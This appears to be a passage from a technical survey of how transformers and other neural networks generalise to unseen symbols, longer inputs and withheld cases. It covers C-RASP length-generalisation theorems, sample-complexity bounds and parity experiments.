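where s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the numbers in the two vectors and ρ is a positive constant. If the symbols are the same, the second term vanishes and the result is positive. If they differ, the result is negative with probability (2/π)·arctan(ρ), which is about 94 percent for ρ = 10 and 99.4 percent for ρ = 100.

Whether training found such a solution depended on how much it changed the network's internal representations. If they changed a lot, the network needed few training symbols, almost regardless of d, but if they barely changed, it could need a number proportional to d². The success is consistent with the symmetry theorem because independent random vectors are almost never exactly at right angles. A new symbol's vector therefore overlaps slightly with those of the training symbols, and these overlaps are the same each time the symbol occurs.

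### Sharing weights between positions

*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) showed that a network can generalise without feature overlap if its weights aren't independent. Mitchell and Bowers used Marcus's copying task with five-digit binary numbers, training on the 16 even numbers and testing on the 16 odd ones. An ordinary network with one layer of weights got 12 percent of the odd numbers right, averaged over 100 runs. A convolutional network got 100 percent. It uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about copying a 1 in the third place also applies to the fifth.

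Sharing weights breaks the first premise of the symmetry theorem. To compensate for a change at one position, the network would need different weights there, but weight sharing prevents this. A network with a different convolutional design learned to distinguish ABA from ABB and applied the distinction to words absent from training.

This refutes the claim that neural networks in general can't generalise outside the space of their training examples. It doesn't refute Marcus's point about ordinary networks, because Mitchell and Bowers chose each design to fit a symmetry they had identified in the task. They acknowledge that solving the copying task alone could be seen as a convenient trick, so they added the second task. Transformers are a more interesting case because nobody designed them for either task.

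### Template tasks

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of problems that includes judging whether two letters match. Each problem uses *templates*, which are strings with placeholders. In the matching problem, the template αα has label +1 and αβ has label −1. Replacing different placeholders with different symbols produces examples such as AA, BB and AB. The learner trains on one alphabet and must then label strings from another, such as CC and CD. Templates can also contain fixed text, as in a short program that sets α to 1 and β to −1 and then prints α.

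They prove that fully connected networks trained by stochastic gradient descent or Adam fail on unseen symbols, however much data they are trained on. The proof relies on a symmetry like the one above. It does not apply to Tong and Pehlevan's networks because their symbols have fixed, overlapping vectors.

Suppose a simplified learner labels a new string by its similarity to the training strings, measured by the number of positions with the same symbol. Neither CC nor CD matches the training strings AA, BB and AB in any position, so the learner can't tell which template either one fits.

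Attention provides the missing information, because it compares the tokens of a string with each other. Whether the first and second symbols match is the same fact for CC as for AA. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide one-layer transformer learns any finite set of templates, provided that no string fits two of them. For every string that fits a template, including strings made of new symbols, the error is at most

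C·√(log(1/δ)/n) + C·√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn). Here n is the number of training examples, and c and C are constants that depend on the task. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability, over all templates and symbols, that an example uses a given symbol in a placeholder. If the training alphabet has 26 equally likely letters, an example of αβ uses any given letter with probability 2/26, so ρ = 13.

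More examples with the same 26 letters reduce only the first term. Halving the second term requires four times as many letters. The theorem gives no value for C, so it can't be used to calculate how many examples are needed. In experiments, even a task with two simple templates required a very large training set.

The theorem covers a simplified form of training that changes only the last layer. All other weights, including the vectors that represent the symbols, keep their random starting values. Real training also changes those vectors, which affects how the model handles new symbols.

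### Predicting a symbol instead of a number

In the tasks so far, the output is a number or a category the learner has seen before. A language model must often output the new symbol itself. The simplest example is the template α with label α. In training, the learner sees that A maps to A, B to B and C to C, and it must then map D to D.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a transformer with attention alone has trouble learning to copy new symbols when its symbol vectors have many dimensions. At the start of training, the loss on familiar symbols can fall at a steady rate, but the loss on a new symbol falls at a rate that approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows. This happens because the updates affect only the directions of the training symbols' vectors, and a random vector with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to all of them. The theorem covers only the beginning of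 training, but in their experiments larger models did worse at copying new symbols.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues propose adding two trainable numbers, a and b, to each attention head. A head computes the relevance of one token to another by multiplying their vectors with a weight matrix in between. Adding a times the identity matrix to this matrix makes it easy for the head to attend from a token to other copies of it. Adding b times the identity matrix to a second matrix, which determines what the head passes on from the tokens it attends to, lets the head pass on a token's vector unchanged except for scale. Like the weight w in Marcus's one-unit network, b applies to every symbol, so learning to copy A, B and C also helps with copying D. They prove that with b, the loss on a new symbol falls from the start of training.

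On several template tasks, the two changes reduced the data needed by about a factor of ten. They also helped slightly with ordinary text. Adding 288 parameters to GPT-2's 117 million reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 64.0 to 60.5 on a small collection of Wikipedia articles and from 16.8 to 16.4 on a larger one.

### Several new symbols at once

When a problem contains several new symbols, the model must tell them apart as well as copy them. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) found that training makes them harder to tell apart. A transformer scores each possible next token by comparing its final internal vector with a stored vector for that token, called the *unembedding*. Many models also use this vector to represent the token in the input.

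Lazić and colleagues prove that the unembeddings of unseen tokens can drift together. If two tokens i and j never occur as targets, a step of gradient descent changes the distance between their vectors W_i and W_j so that

new distance ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × old distance.

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the penalty on squared weights, r is the maximum length of the final internal vector, and p is the highest probability the model gives either token on any training example. As the model learns that these tokens never occur, p approaches 0, and the distance then shrinks by a fraction of about λη at each step.

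This can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors of unseen tokens also became similar in experiments with λ = 0, where the bound allows no shrinking. They probably also become similar because training makes all unseen tokens less probable after the same texts, which pushes their vectors in nearly the same direction.

Lazić and colleagues trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems with rules such as "if A then B". The model had to write out each newly derived fact before answering, which required it to copy symbols. Training used between 150 and 9,600 symbols, and the tests used 100 tokens held out of training. The standard transformer failed even when only the symbol in the question was new, usually because it left that symbol out of its reasoning or wrote a familiar one instead. Attention heads designed for copying, similar to those with the added b, solved this case when the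 model had trained on 9,600 symbols. With fewer symbols, some models succeeded early in training but later lost the ability.

When every symbol in the problem was new, copying heads alone were not enough, however many symbols the model had trained on. Every model generalised when all token vectors were kept at their random starting values, and adding copying heads then raised accuracy or reduced the number of training symbols needed. This fits the theorem on template tasks, which also assumes fixed vectors. Resetting the vectors to new random values every 100 steps also worked if the model had copying heads or enough training symbols. Models with copying heads needed these resets only during the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps, unless they had only 150 training symbols. After the resets stopped, the vectors of unseen tokens became similar again, but the model could apparently still tell them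 apart.

Fixed vectors are a poor solution for a general-purpose model, because they made predictions on ordinary web text considerably worse.

The same problem occurs in released models. Google's Gemma 3 models reserve 99 tokens for later use. In the smallest instruction-tuned version, with a billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of these tokens was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens (1 means the same direction). In the version with 27 billion parameters, the averages were 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90 percent accuracy with the reserved tokens as symbols, and about 500 with letters or adjectives.

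In practice, a new name usually consists of several familiar tokens, so its parts have well-trained vectors. Lazić and colleagues tested this with symbols of up to five letters. The models handled new symbols well at lengths they had trained on, but did worse on symbols one letter longer, which they sometimes cut short.

### Familiar tokens in new roles

Large language models can apply an abstract pattern to arbitrary familiar tokens. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues gave Llama3-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of random English tokens, followed by the first two tokens of a third example. The model completed the pattern correctly 95 percent of the time.

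Yang, Campbell and colleagues traced this to three groups of attention heads. In early layers, some heads mark the last token of each example as an A or a B, depending on which earlier token it matches. Heads in the middle layers predict whether an A or a B comes next, and later heads look up the token with that role in the unfinished example. To test this, the researchers took pairs of prompts in which the same token was an A in one and a B in the other. Copying the heads' outputs from one prompt to the other shifted the model's prediction as expected. Disabling the most important heads in any of the groups reduced the probability of the correct answer to nearly zero. However, the outputs of the first two groups also carried some information about the particular tokens, so these roles are not perfectly abstract.

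In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (November 2026) asked whether such mechanisms come from the transformer's design or from its training data. They trained models from scratch on a similar task and measured how often swapping a model's internal representation of A for that of B switched its answer to that of the other pattern. The swap never worked with 50 different tokens in the training data, worked 5 percent of the time with 100, and nearly always worked with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, increasing the number of patterns from two to ten raised the rate from 5 to 95 percent. Diversity mainly affected how soon the mechanism appeared, since models trained on few different tokens also developed it if training continued long after they had become accurate.

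In another experiment, each training token appeared only as an A or only as a B, and the test reversed these roles. Models trained with 100 distinct tokens failed, while those trained with 10,000 succeeded. A preference for short descriptions would explain this, because a list of token roles grows with the number of tokens.

Li and Webb found the same pattern in fully connected networks and conclude that data diversity matters more than architecture. This is consistent with the proof that such networks fail on template tasks. The proof concerns symbols that the network has never seen, whereas every token in the reversed test had appeared in training, which had updated that token's weights.

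## Applying rules to longer inputs

If a model is trained on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ with n up to 25, a string with a larger n contains the same symbols but is longer than any in training. A transformer can process the longer string if its position encoding covers that length. If its weights implement a procedure that is correct at every length, the model needs no further training. Whether training finds such weights depends strongly on the rule.

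Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers to count. Given 2 and 5, the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. Models trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of up to 150, the longest tested. Models trained on *parity*, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, did no better than guessing on strings only five symbols longer than those in training. Untrained position vectors can't explain this failure, because training examples started at random places in the context window, so every position vector was trained.

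### The RASP-L conjecture

RASP is a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Zhou and colleagues defined a restricted version, RASP-L, that leaves out operations they expected to be hard to learn. Numbers in RASP-L are bounded. A program may compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it may not do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the string.

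They conjectured that a transformer with near-perfect accuracy on familiar lengths is likely to handle longer inputs if

- a single transformer can produce the correct next token at every length,
- a short RASP-L program does the same, and
- the training data are diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The last condition excludes shortcuts, just as the guarantee for the MDL learner does. In effect, the conjecture is that transformers tend to learn rules with short descriptions in RASP-L. Zhou and colleagues also give an example in which RASP-L correctly predicts what a transformer learns and the lowest-degree polynomial does not.

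In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou et al. (2023) found short programs for counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a string in which no symbol repeats. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on all four tasks. They found no simple program for parity, addition, or copying a string with repeated symbols, and transformers failed to generalise on all three. Copying without repeats is easy because the model can look up the last symbol it wrote in the input and write the symbol that follows. With repeats, that symbol may appear in several places, so the model has to keep track of its exact position. The diversity of the training data also mattered, since models trained to count on sequences of a single length didn't generalise at all.

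Changing the tasks gives better evidence. Zhou and colleagues labelled the digits of each number with letters, so that the model could match them up without arithmetic on positions, and had it write the sum from the last digit to the first, so that each carry depends on what the model has just written. Most runs solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries once training covered more than 40 digits. Adding with the digits in the usual order takes a much longer program, and models failed the same test until the training data contained carry chains of all lengths in equal proportion.

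*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out a practical weakness in the conjecture. Nobody had fully formalised RASP-L, so when no simple program was known for a task, it was hard to prove that none existed.

### Programs that count

C-RASP, short for counting RASP, is an exactly defined programming language. At each position of a string, a program can check which symbol is there and count the positions so far at which some condition holds. It can also add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". Attention can do the counting by averaging over all positions so far.

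*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) gives a short program for brackets that nest at most four deep. In the program, *a* is an opening bracket, *b* is a closing bracket, and #*a* is the number of *a*'s so far.

1. #a − #b ≥ 0
2. #a − #b ≤ 4
3. Lines 1 and 2 both hold.
4. Line 3 has held at every position so far.
5. #a = #b
6. Lines 4 and 5 both hold.

The program accepts a string if line 6 holds at the last position. On aabb, the difference #a − #b goes 1, 2, 1, 0, and the program accepts. On abba, it goes 1, 0, −1, 0, so line 1 fails at the third position and the program rejects, even though the final counts match. Line 4 implicitly counts the positions where line 3 failed and requires that there be none. Because one count depends on another, the program has depth two. A similar program for aⁿbⁿ accepts if #a = #b at the end and no b appears anywhere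 before an a.

Huang and colleagues extend C-RASP with two kinds of condition on positions. Periodic conditions hold at regular intervals, such as every even position, and local conditions concern symbols a fixed distance back. Below, C-RASP includes both unless stated otherwise.

### A guarantee in the limit

Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised learner eventually generalises to longer inputs on every rule that a C-RASP program computes. For each n, the learner considers transformers with room for n symbols and keeps those that are right on all inputs of up to n/2 symbols. From these, it picks one whose complexity penalty is within 1/n of the lowest. The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the size of the weights, and how strongly positions attend to each other regardless of their content. For each such rule, there is a length N₀ such that for every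 n > N₀, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to n symbols.

The proof works by elimination. A C-RASP program translates into transformers whose penalty stays below a fixed bound for every n, so the penalties of the chosen transformers are also bounded. Only finitely many procedures have a penalty that low. The learner discards each wrong one once training covers the shortest length at which it makes a mistake, so eventually only correct ones remain. The proof does not show how to calculate N₀.

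The learner is trained very differently from an ordinary model. It sees every input of up to n/2 symbols, fits them perfectly and minimises a penalty that nobody uses in practice. However, Huang and colleagues argue that standard random initial weights tend to keep the penalty's attention term small. The theorem covers transformers with absolute position encodings or none, and requires that positions affect the computation only through the distances between them.

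Even so, C-RASP predicted the results of ordinary training well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the models succeeded on longer inputs when a C-RASP program existed for the task and failed when none did. On 17 regular languages, the models generalised on the 13 for which the researchers found programs and failed on the four for which they proved that none exists. The researchers searched for settings that worked on lengths up to 100, so the successes show what is possible with well-chosen settings, not what a typical run achieves. The failures are more convincing because they persisted despite this search.

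Some languages that have no C-RASP program look very simple. One consists of strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last symbol other than e is a b. A two-state machine can recognise it by storing the latest a or b. A C-RASP program can count all the a's and b's, but it can't find the latest one if it may be arbitrarily far back. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses this limit to explain why transformers keep making errors on FlipFlop, a task in which the model must recall the most recently stored bit.

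### Why parity, copying and addition fall outside

Each 1 added to a string changes its parity, but the result of a comparison such as #1 ≥ 7 changes only once, so a fixed number of comparisons can't account for all the changes in parity. Deeper programs can also count the positions at which earlier comparisons held, but Huang and colleagues prove that these programs still can't compute parity, even with periodic and local conditions. Periodic conditions do work for strings that contain only 1s, because the count of 1s then equals the position, which is no longer true once a 0 appears.

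The theorem doesn't cover copying and addition, for another reason. When a transformer of the kind in the theorem reads a string of 2N symbols, a message of K·log N bits about the first half is enough to work out everything the transformer computes in the second half, where K doesn't depend on N. Roughly, the computation in the second half needs only counts from the first. But copying an arbitrary string of N bits requires N bits of information about it, which exceeds K·log N for large enough N, whatever K is.

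One way around the limit on parity is to let the amount of computation grow with the input, as recursive models do. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) uses transformers that repeat a block of layers more times on harder inputs. They generalised to longer inputs better than the baselines on tasks including parity, copying and addition.

### What written steps add

A model can also apply a rule to longer inputs by using a chain of thought. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof et al., 2026) gives a chain of thought for parity that needs only counting. For the input 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", which is one word more than there are 1s, and the last word is the answer. At each step, the model compares the number of words it has written with the number of 1s in the input. If the words don't yet outnumber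 the 1s, it writes the opposite of the previous word. C-RASP can express both the comparison and the choice of the next word.

In general, a transformer with a chain of thought can carry out any computation, given the right weights and enough steps. Without one, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which consists of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve if their gates can take majority votes. Kraus and colleagues prove that the extra power disappears under a stricter requirement. If the alphabet is finite and a C-RASP program can produce every token of the chain of thought, the problem is in TC⁰ after all. The guarantee of Huang and colleagues therefore can't extend to problems outside that class, however long the chain of thought. One such problem is probably tracking five objects through a series of shuffles, on which the chain-of-thought model of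 Wang, Hu and colleagues did no better than guessing. ("Probably" because the proof relies on a standard conjecture about circuits.)

The guarantee holds again if the alphabet can grow with the problem. Kraus and colleagues show how to write out the run of any Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, so that the idealised learner generalises to longer runs. Writing out a run raises two difficulties for C-RASP.

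The model has to find a particular cell of the tape, which is as hard as copying with repeats. Kraus and colleagues solve this by giving every cell its own *signpost* token. The model also has to find the latest of all the values that cell has held. For this, the record lists only changes, such as "cell 7: 0 to 1". If cell 7 started at 0 and the record contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, its value is now 1. The model can compute this from the two counts without knowing which change came last.

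Both devices helped small GPT-2 models handle longer inputs in experiments. After training on lengths of up to 30, models that used the counting format for parity worked well up to length 60, while models that used a more obvious chain of thought failed. On the shuffling task, models with signposts succeeded up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved the results further. Kraus and colleagues report the three best seeds, chosen with validation data that included longer inputs, so typical runs may do worse.

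### How long the training strings must be

The guarantee in the limit has little practical use if N₀ is a billion. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, therefore ask how long training strings must be to learn a rule of complexity c, such as a program of c bits. They define the *length complexity* as the smallest n such that any two different rules of complexity at most c disagree on some string of length at most n.

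This is exactly the training length that the best possible learner needs. If the training strings are shorter, at least two rules agree on all of them, so any learner may pick the wrong one. If the training set contains every string up to length n, only one rule of complexity at most c fits, so a learner that returns the simplest rule that fits, such as the MDL learner, will find it.

Chen and colleagues show that strings of length up to 2c − 2 are enough to identify a finite-state machine with c states. A two-state machine recognises parity, so a learner that returns the smallest machine consistent with its data needs only the seven strings of at most two bits. Since parity takes so little data to identify, it is hard for transformers because of how they represent rules.

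For any c there are only finitely many rules, so the length complexity is always finite. However, it may be impossible to compute it, or even an upper bound on it. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable bound exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two programs define the same language.

- Suppose there is a computable bound. To compare two programs of complexity at most c, compute the bound for c and run both programs on every string up to that length. If they agree on all of them, they define the same language.
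- Suppose an algorithm can compare programs. List all programs of complexity at most c and find the pairs that differ. For each such pair, try longer and longer strings until the two disagree, which must happen eventually. The longest string needed for any pair gives the length complexity.

No algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars define the same language, so there is no computable bound on how long training inputs must be to guarantee that a learner of these grammars generalizes to longer ones. For C-RASP programs of depth one with whole-number parameters of size at most T, Chen and colleagues proved a bound of order T². They also proved a bound for some programs of depth two and left the general case open.

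### No computable bound from depth two

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues settled the general case in the negative. Their proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues turn every such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution, and no string otherwise:

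1. Rewrite the equation as a list of small ones of the forms x = 5, x + y = z and x·y = z.
2. Represent the value of each variable by the number of times its letter occurs. The string xxxxx then represents x = 5. For x + y = z, a program checks that #x + #y = #z.
3. Represent x·y = z by a string in which x and z stand in a fixed pattern. For 2·3 = 6 it is xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY (without the spaces), which has two x's, three y's and six z's.
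4. Join the strings for all the small equations with separators, and check that each variable has the same count in every part.

Step 3 uses capital letters because C-RASP can't directly count only the z's in the current block. Instead, the program checks that at every y, #z exceeds #Z by exactly #x, and that at every Y, #z and #Z are equal. This forces each block of z's to be as long as the block of x's at the start, so #z is #x times #y.

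The resulting program has depth two. If length complexity had a computable bound, one could test the program on all strings up to that bound. If the program rejected them all, it would be equivalent to a program that rejects everything, and the equation would have no solution. This procedure would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable, so no computable function bounds the length complexity of C-RASP.

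The same applies to transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, because they recognise exactly the languages that C-RASP can define without conditions on positions. This is consistent with the theorem of Huang and colleagues, which guarantees only that some N₀ exists. But developers have no general method to confirm, from the size of the program alone, that the training strings are long enough.

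The result concerns the worst program of each size. Programs that encode hard equations are unlike the rules people usually want a model to learn, and a particular rule, such as the one for brackets, may need only short strings. Chen and colleagues' bound for depth two still holds because it covers a smaller class, which excludes comparisons with a constant, such as #a − #b ≤ 4. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that this class can't express nesting of bounded depth.

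### Bounds for more limited transformers

A computable bound on length complexity exists if the transformer also rounds inside attention. Such a transformer can count only up to a fixed number, and can't compare two counts that both grow without limit. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that its length complexity is exponential in a polynomial of its precision, width and depth.

They also show that no general bound can be better than exponential. A program that accepts only the string of exactly n a's has to specify n, which takes about log₂ n bits. With 20 bits, n can be about a million. The learner can't distinguish this program from one that rejects everything until it sees that string.

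This bound, however, covers far fewer rules. A finite-state machine can simulate any transformer of this kind, so none of them can recognise aⁿbⁿ for every n.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, ask for less than exact agreement. Suppose two one-layer transformers give outputs within ε of each other on all strings of up to N symbols. Izzo and colleagues prove that the outputs then differ by at most a constant times ε on strings of any length, if N is at least of order

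max( 2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷s⁶τ²/ε² ).

Here p is the precision in bits, and γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one. L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of any periodic conditions, s is the number of symbols in the alphabet, and τ is how far back local conditions reach. The first term ensures that attention is concentrated on the highest-scoring positions. It can be very large: with p = 16 and γ = 0.5, it is about four billion. Halving ε quadruples the second term, and doubling the alphabet multiplies it by 64.

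The proof shows that for every long string there is a short one on which both transformers behave almost the same. If the outputs depend only on the proportions of the symbols, for example, a string of 300 symbols, a third of them a's, can replace a string of a million with the same proportion. The transformers agree on the short string, so they must nearly agree on the long one. For a class of two-layer transformers with exact arithmetic, a similar argument gives a bound that is polynomial in 1/ε but exponential in the size of the first layer's weights. This result does not contradict the uncomputability theorem because it requires smooth functions, whereas a comparison such as #a ≥ #b can change from false to true when one symbol changes.

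In the experiments, the error levelled off as the test strings got longer. This plateau was lower with longer training strings, and higher with larger weights, longer periods and larger alphabets. These results are consistent with the form of the bounds but provide little evidence about the exponents.

### A few long strings or many short ones

All the bounds so far assume that the learner sees every string up to some length. A two-letter alphabet has about two million strings of length 20 or less, and larger alphabets have far more, so in practice a learner sees only a sample. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) gives a bound that covers both the number of training strings and their length.

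A transformer that rounds everywhere and has no position encodings can record that something has occurred but can't erase that record. If we run the target transformer and the learned one side by side, a finite-state machine can track whether they have disagreed yet, and this machine never returns to a state it has left. Let C be an upper bound on the number of times the machine can change state.

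Suppose the training set consists of N strings drawn uniformly from all strings of up to K letters over an alphabet of s letters. As long as the machine has not reached a final state, at least one letter moves it on, so a random letter does so with probability at least 1/s. After K letters, the machine has therefore reached a final state with probability at least a(K), the chance of getting at least C heads in K tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/s. So among long strings on which the two transformers disagree, at least a share a(K) already reveal the disagreement within K letters. It follows that the error on long strings is at most 1/a(K) times the error on strings of K letters, which an argument like the classical one can bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every test length from K upwards is at most

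ρB / (N·a(K)).

B depends on the sizes of the two transformers, the number format and δ. Here ρ is s/(s − 1), not the weight ratio from domain adaptation, and is needed because only about (s − 1)/s of the training strings have the full K letters.

Suppose the alphabet has two letters and C = 10. N₀ now stands for ρB/ε, the number of strings that would be enough to reach error ε if a(K) were 1.

| Longest training string, K | Strings needed | Letters needed, at K per string |
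|---|---|---|
| below 10 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10 | 1,024 N₀ | 10,240 N₀ |
| 12 | 52 N₀ | 622 N₀ |
| 15 | 6.6 N₀ | 99 N₀ |
| 20 | 1.7 N₀ | 34 N₀ |
| 25 | 1.1 N₀ | 28 N₀ |
| 40 | 1.0 N₀ | 40 N₀ |

At K = 10, the machine is certain to have reached a final state only if all ten letters moved it on, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Doubling the length cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Beyond about 25 letters, lengthening the strings increases the total number of letters needed. Henry and colleagues also construct rules and input distributions for which the expected error is at least a constant times B/(N·a(K)), for a suitable B, so the trade-off isn't just an artefact of the proof.

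Experiments tested these predictions with ordinary training on three families of tasks, using ten seeds. The model had to detect whether at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's had occurred, detect whether all k letters of an alphabet had occurred, or identify which letters had followed earlier copies of the current letter. Computing the rule for a larger k requires a larger transformer. In all three families, a larger k also required longer training strings and more of them. When the test strings were five times as long as the training strings, training on a few long strings often gave better results than training on many short ones with the same total number of letters.

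One task is to detect whether a string contains every letter of its alphabet. With 15 letters, only about 3 in a million random strings of length 15 contain them all, compared with about 78 percent of strings of length 60. A training set of short random strings would therefore contain almost no positive examples.

The size of the model being trained mattered much less than the size of the target. Henry and colleagues explain this with a learner called Guess & Check, which draws random weights until it finds some that fit the training data. A large network can compute a simple rule with many different settings of its weights, so random draws favour simple rules. B grows with the trained model's width times the target's width for Guess & Check, but with the square of the trained model's width for a learner that may return any weights that fit. If the model and target both have two layers, with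 widths of 256 and 8, the leading term is about 8,300 for Guess & Check and 131,000 for the other learner. In the experiments, the trained model's size mattered even less than the smaller number implies.

The threshold C is the weakest part of the theory. Henry and colleagues prove that any general upper bound on the number of state changes must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the number format can represent. A 16-bit format can represent up to 65,536 values, so the guarantee can require training strings of tens of thousands of symbols or more, whereas the transformers that Huang and colleagues tested often generalised after training on strings of 50 symbols. The bounds therefore help predict what makes a rule harder to learn, but they are not useful for choosing a training length.

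None of these theorems describes gradient descent either. They assume a learner that finds the simplest rule, minimises a special penalty, draws weights at random or returns any weights that fit. Gradient descent may miss a solution that such a learner would find, and its success often depends on the random seed and the learning rate. The quantitative bounds also do not cover the position encodings of most current language models.

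### How much data transformers need for each length

Measurements can partly fill this gap. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) used over 200,000 training runs to find the smallest training set from which a model learns to add numbers modulo m, which is parity when m = 2. They counted a training set as large enough if at least one of 15 combinations of learning rate and seed succeeded. For parity, with lengths drawn evenly from 2 up to a maximum, the smallest training sets were as follows.

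| Model and training signal | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 bits | Up to 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final answer only | 37 | 549 | not learned |
| Transformer, chain of thought | 36 | 198 | 744 |
| LSTM, final answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 |
| LSTM, running answer after each bit | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Training in these tests covered every length tested, so the transformer has trouble with parity even at lengths it has trained on. The format affects both architectures. The chain of thought here starts only after the whole input, so the LSTM has to retrieve the input from its fixed-size state. This is probably why it needed 692 training strings for inputs of up to 10 bits with a chain of thought.

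Ebrahimi and colleagues also filled the training set with the shortest strings first, using up each length before moving on to the next. The transformer with a chain of thought then needed about a million strings to learn parity for up to 20 bits. There are about 1.05 million strings of 2 to 19 bits, and up to a fifth of those at each length were set aside for validation, so 20-bit strings first appear in training at roughly this point. The transformer apparently learned that length only when it saw examples of it. The LSTM needed 16 strings, none of which can have had more than four bits, to learn parity for up to 30 bits from final answers alone. Sixteen strings is close to the theoretical minimum for a learner that prefers small finite-state machines.

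Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much a model reuses what it learns across input lengths. Their *sharing factor* is the total data that separate models need to learn one length each, divided by the data that one model needs to learn all the lengths together. For addition modulo 5 with up to 10 numbers, the sharing factor was 0.28 for transformers with a chain of thought, so a single model needed about 3.6 times as much data as nine separate models combined. For recurrent networks, it was far above 1 without a chain of thought and about 1 with one. The models with high sharing factors were also the ones that worked on longer inputs.

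These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Henry and colleagues, who found that longer training strings helped transformers a great deal, because the tasks differ in a way that matters in the theory. A machine that checks whether a string contains every letter of the alphabet never goes back to an earlier state, because later letters can't undo the appearance of earlier ones. A running sum modulo 5, however, keeps returning to the same five values. Transformers that round everywhere and have no position encodings can't compute such a sum for inputs of every length without writing out intermediate steps, so the bound of Henry and colleagues doesn't apply to this task.

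## Inferring cases and combinations left out of training

A training set can contain enough information to work out the correct output for a case even if it never gives that output. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tests whether a transformer can do this with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all change together in steps. Each cell's next value is the XOR of its own current value and those of its two neighbours, so it is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. The rule's truth table has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells.

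Gray withholds one entry by leaving the model's prediction for the middle cell out of the training loss wherever the hidden pattern occurs. The model still reads rows that contain the pattern, so only the label is missing from training and the test inputs are not out of distribution.

### Why similar patterns give the wrong answer

Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, for which the correct output is 1. The other seven patterns are as follows.

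| Bits that differ from 111 | Patterns | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| 2 | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| 3 | 000 | 0 |

A similarity-based predictor weights the output of each known pattern by w₁, w₂ or w₃ when it differs from the hidden pattern in one, two or three bits, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0. The total weight for 1 minus the total weight for 0 is 3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃, which is never positive, so the predictor never favors the correct output, 1. It also never favors the correct output for any other hidden pattern, because changing one bit always flips the XOR.

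Gray proves similar results for kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel and for decision trees. A branch of a tree groups patterns that share certain bits, and exactly half of any group of two or more have output 1. If the hidden pattern belongs to the group, most of the remaining patterns have the opposite output. Abbe and colleagues found that some networks learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits, but this also fails here. If we write 0 as −1, the polynomial gives −7 for the hidden pattern instead of 1.

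These proofs concern similarity between the inputs as given. One could design features that make the correct answer the most similar one, but Gray points out that this requires knowing the answer.

### Two steps determine the missing entry

A wrong output for the hidden pattern causes errors one step later, in cells that the loss does score. Suppose the row is 0011100, with 0s on either side, and the model wrongly outputs 0 for 111.

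| | Correct rule | Wrong entry for 111 |
|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0101010 | 0100010 |
| After two steps | 1101011 | 1110111 |

The three middle cells are wrong after two steps. None of them depends on a hidden pattern in the correct first-step row, so all three count towards the loss. If the other seven entries are known, only two truth tables are possible, and this example rules out one of them.

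Gray checked this with an equation solver that treated every hidden output in a row as a separate unknown. One step of data determined none of them, but two steps determined them all, with an average of about 31 equations for 12.5 unknowns. So when the transformer gets the missing entry right, it has inferred it from indirect evidence in the data, whereas a learner has to guess beyond the data with the yellow pixel.

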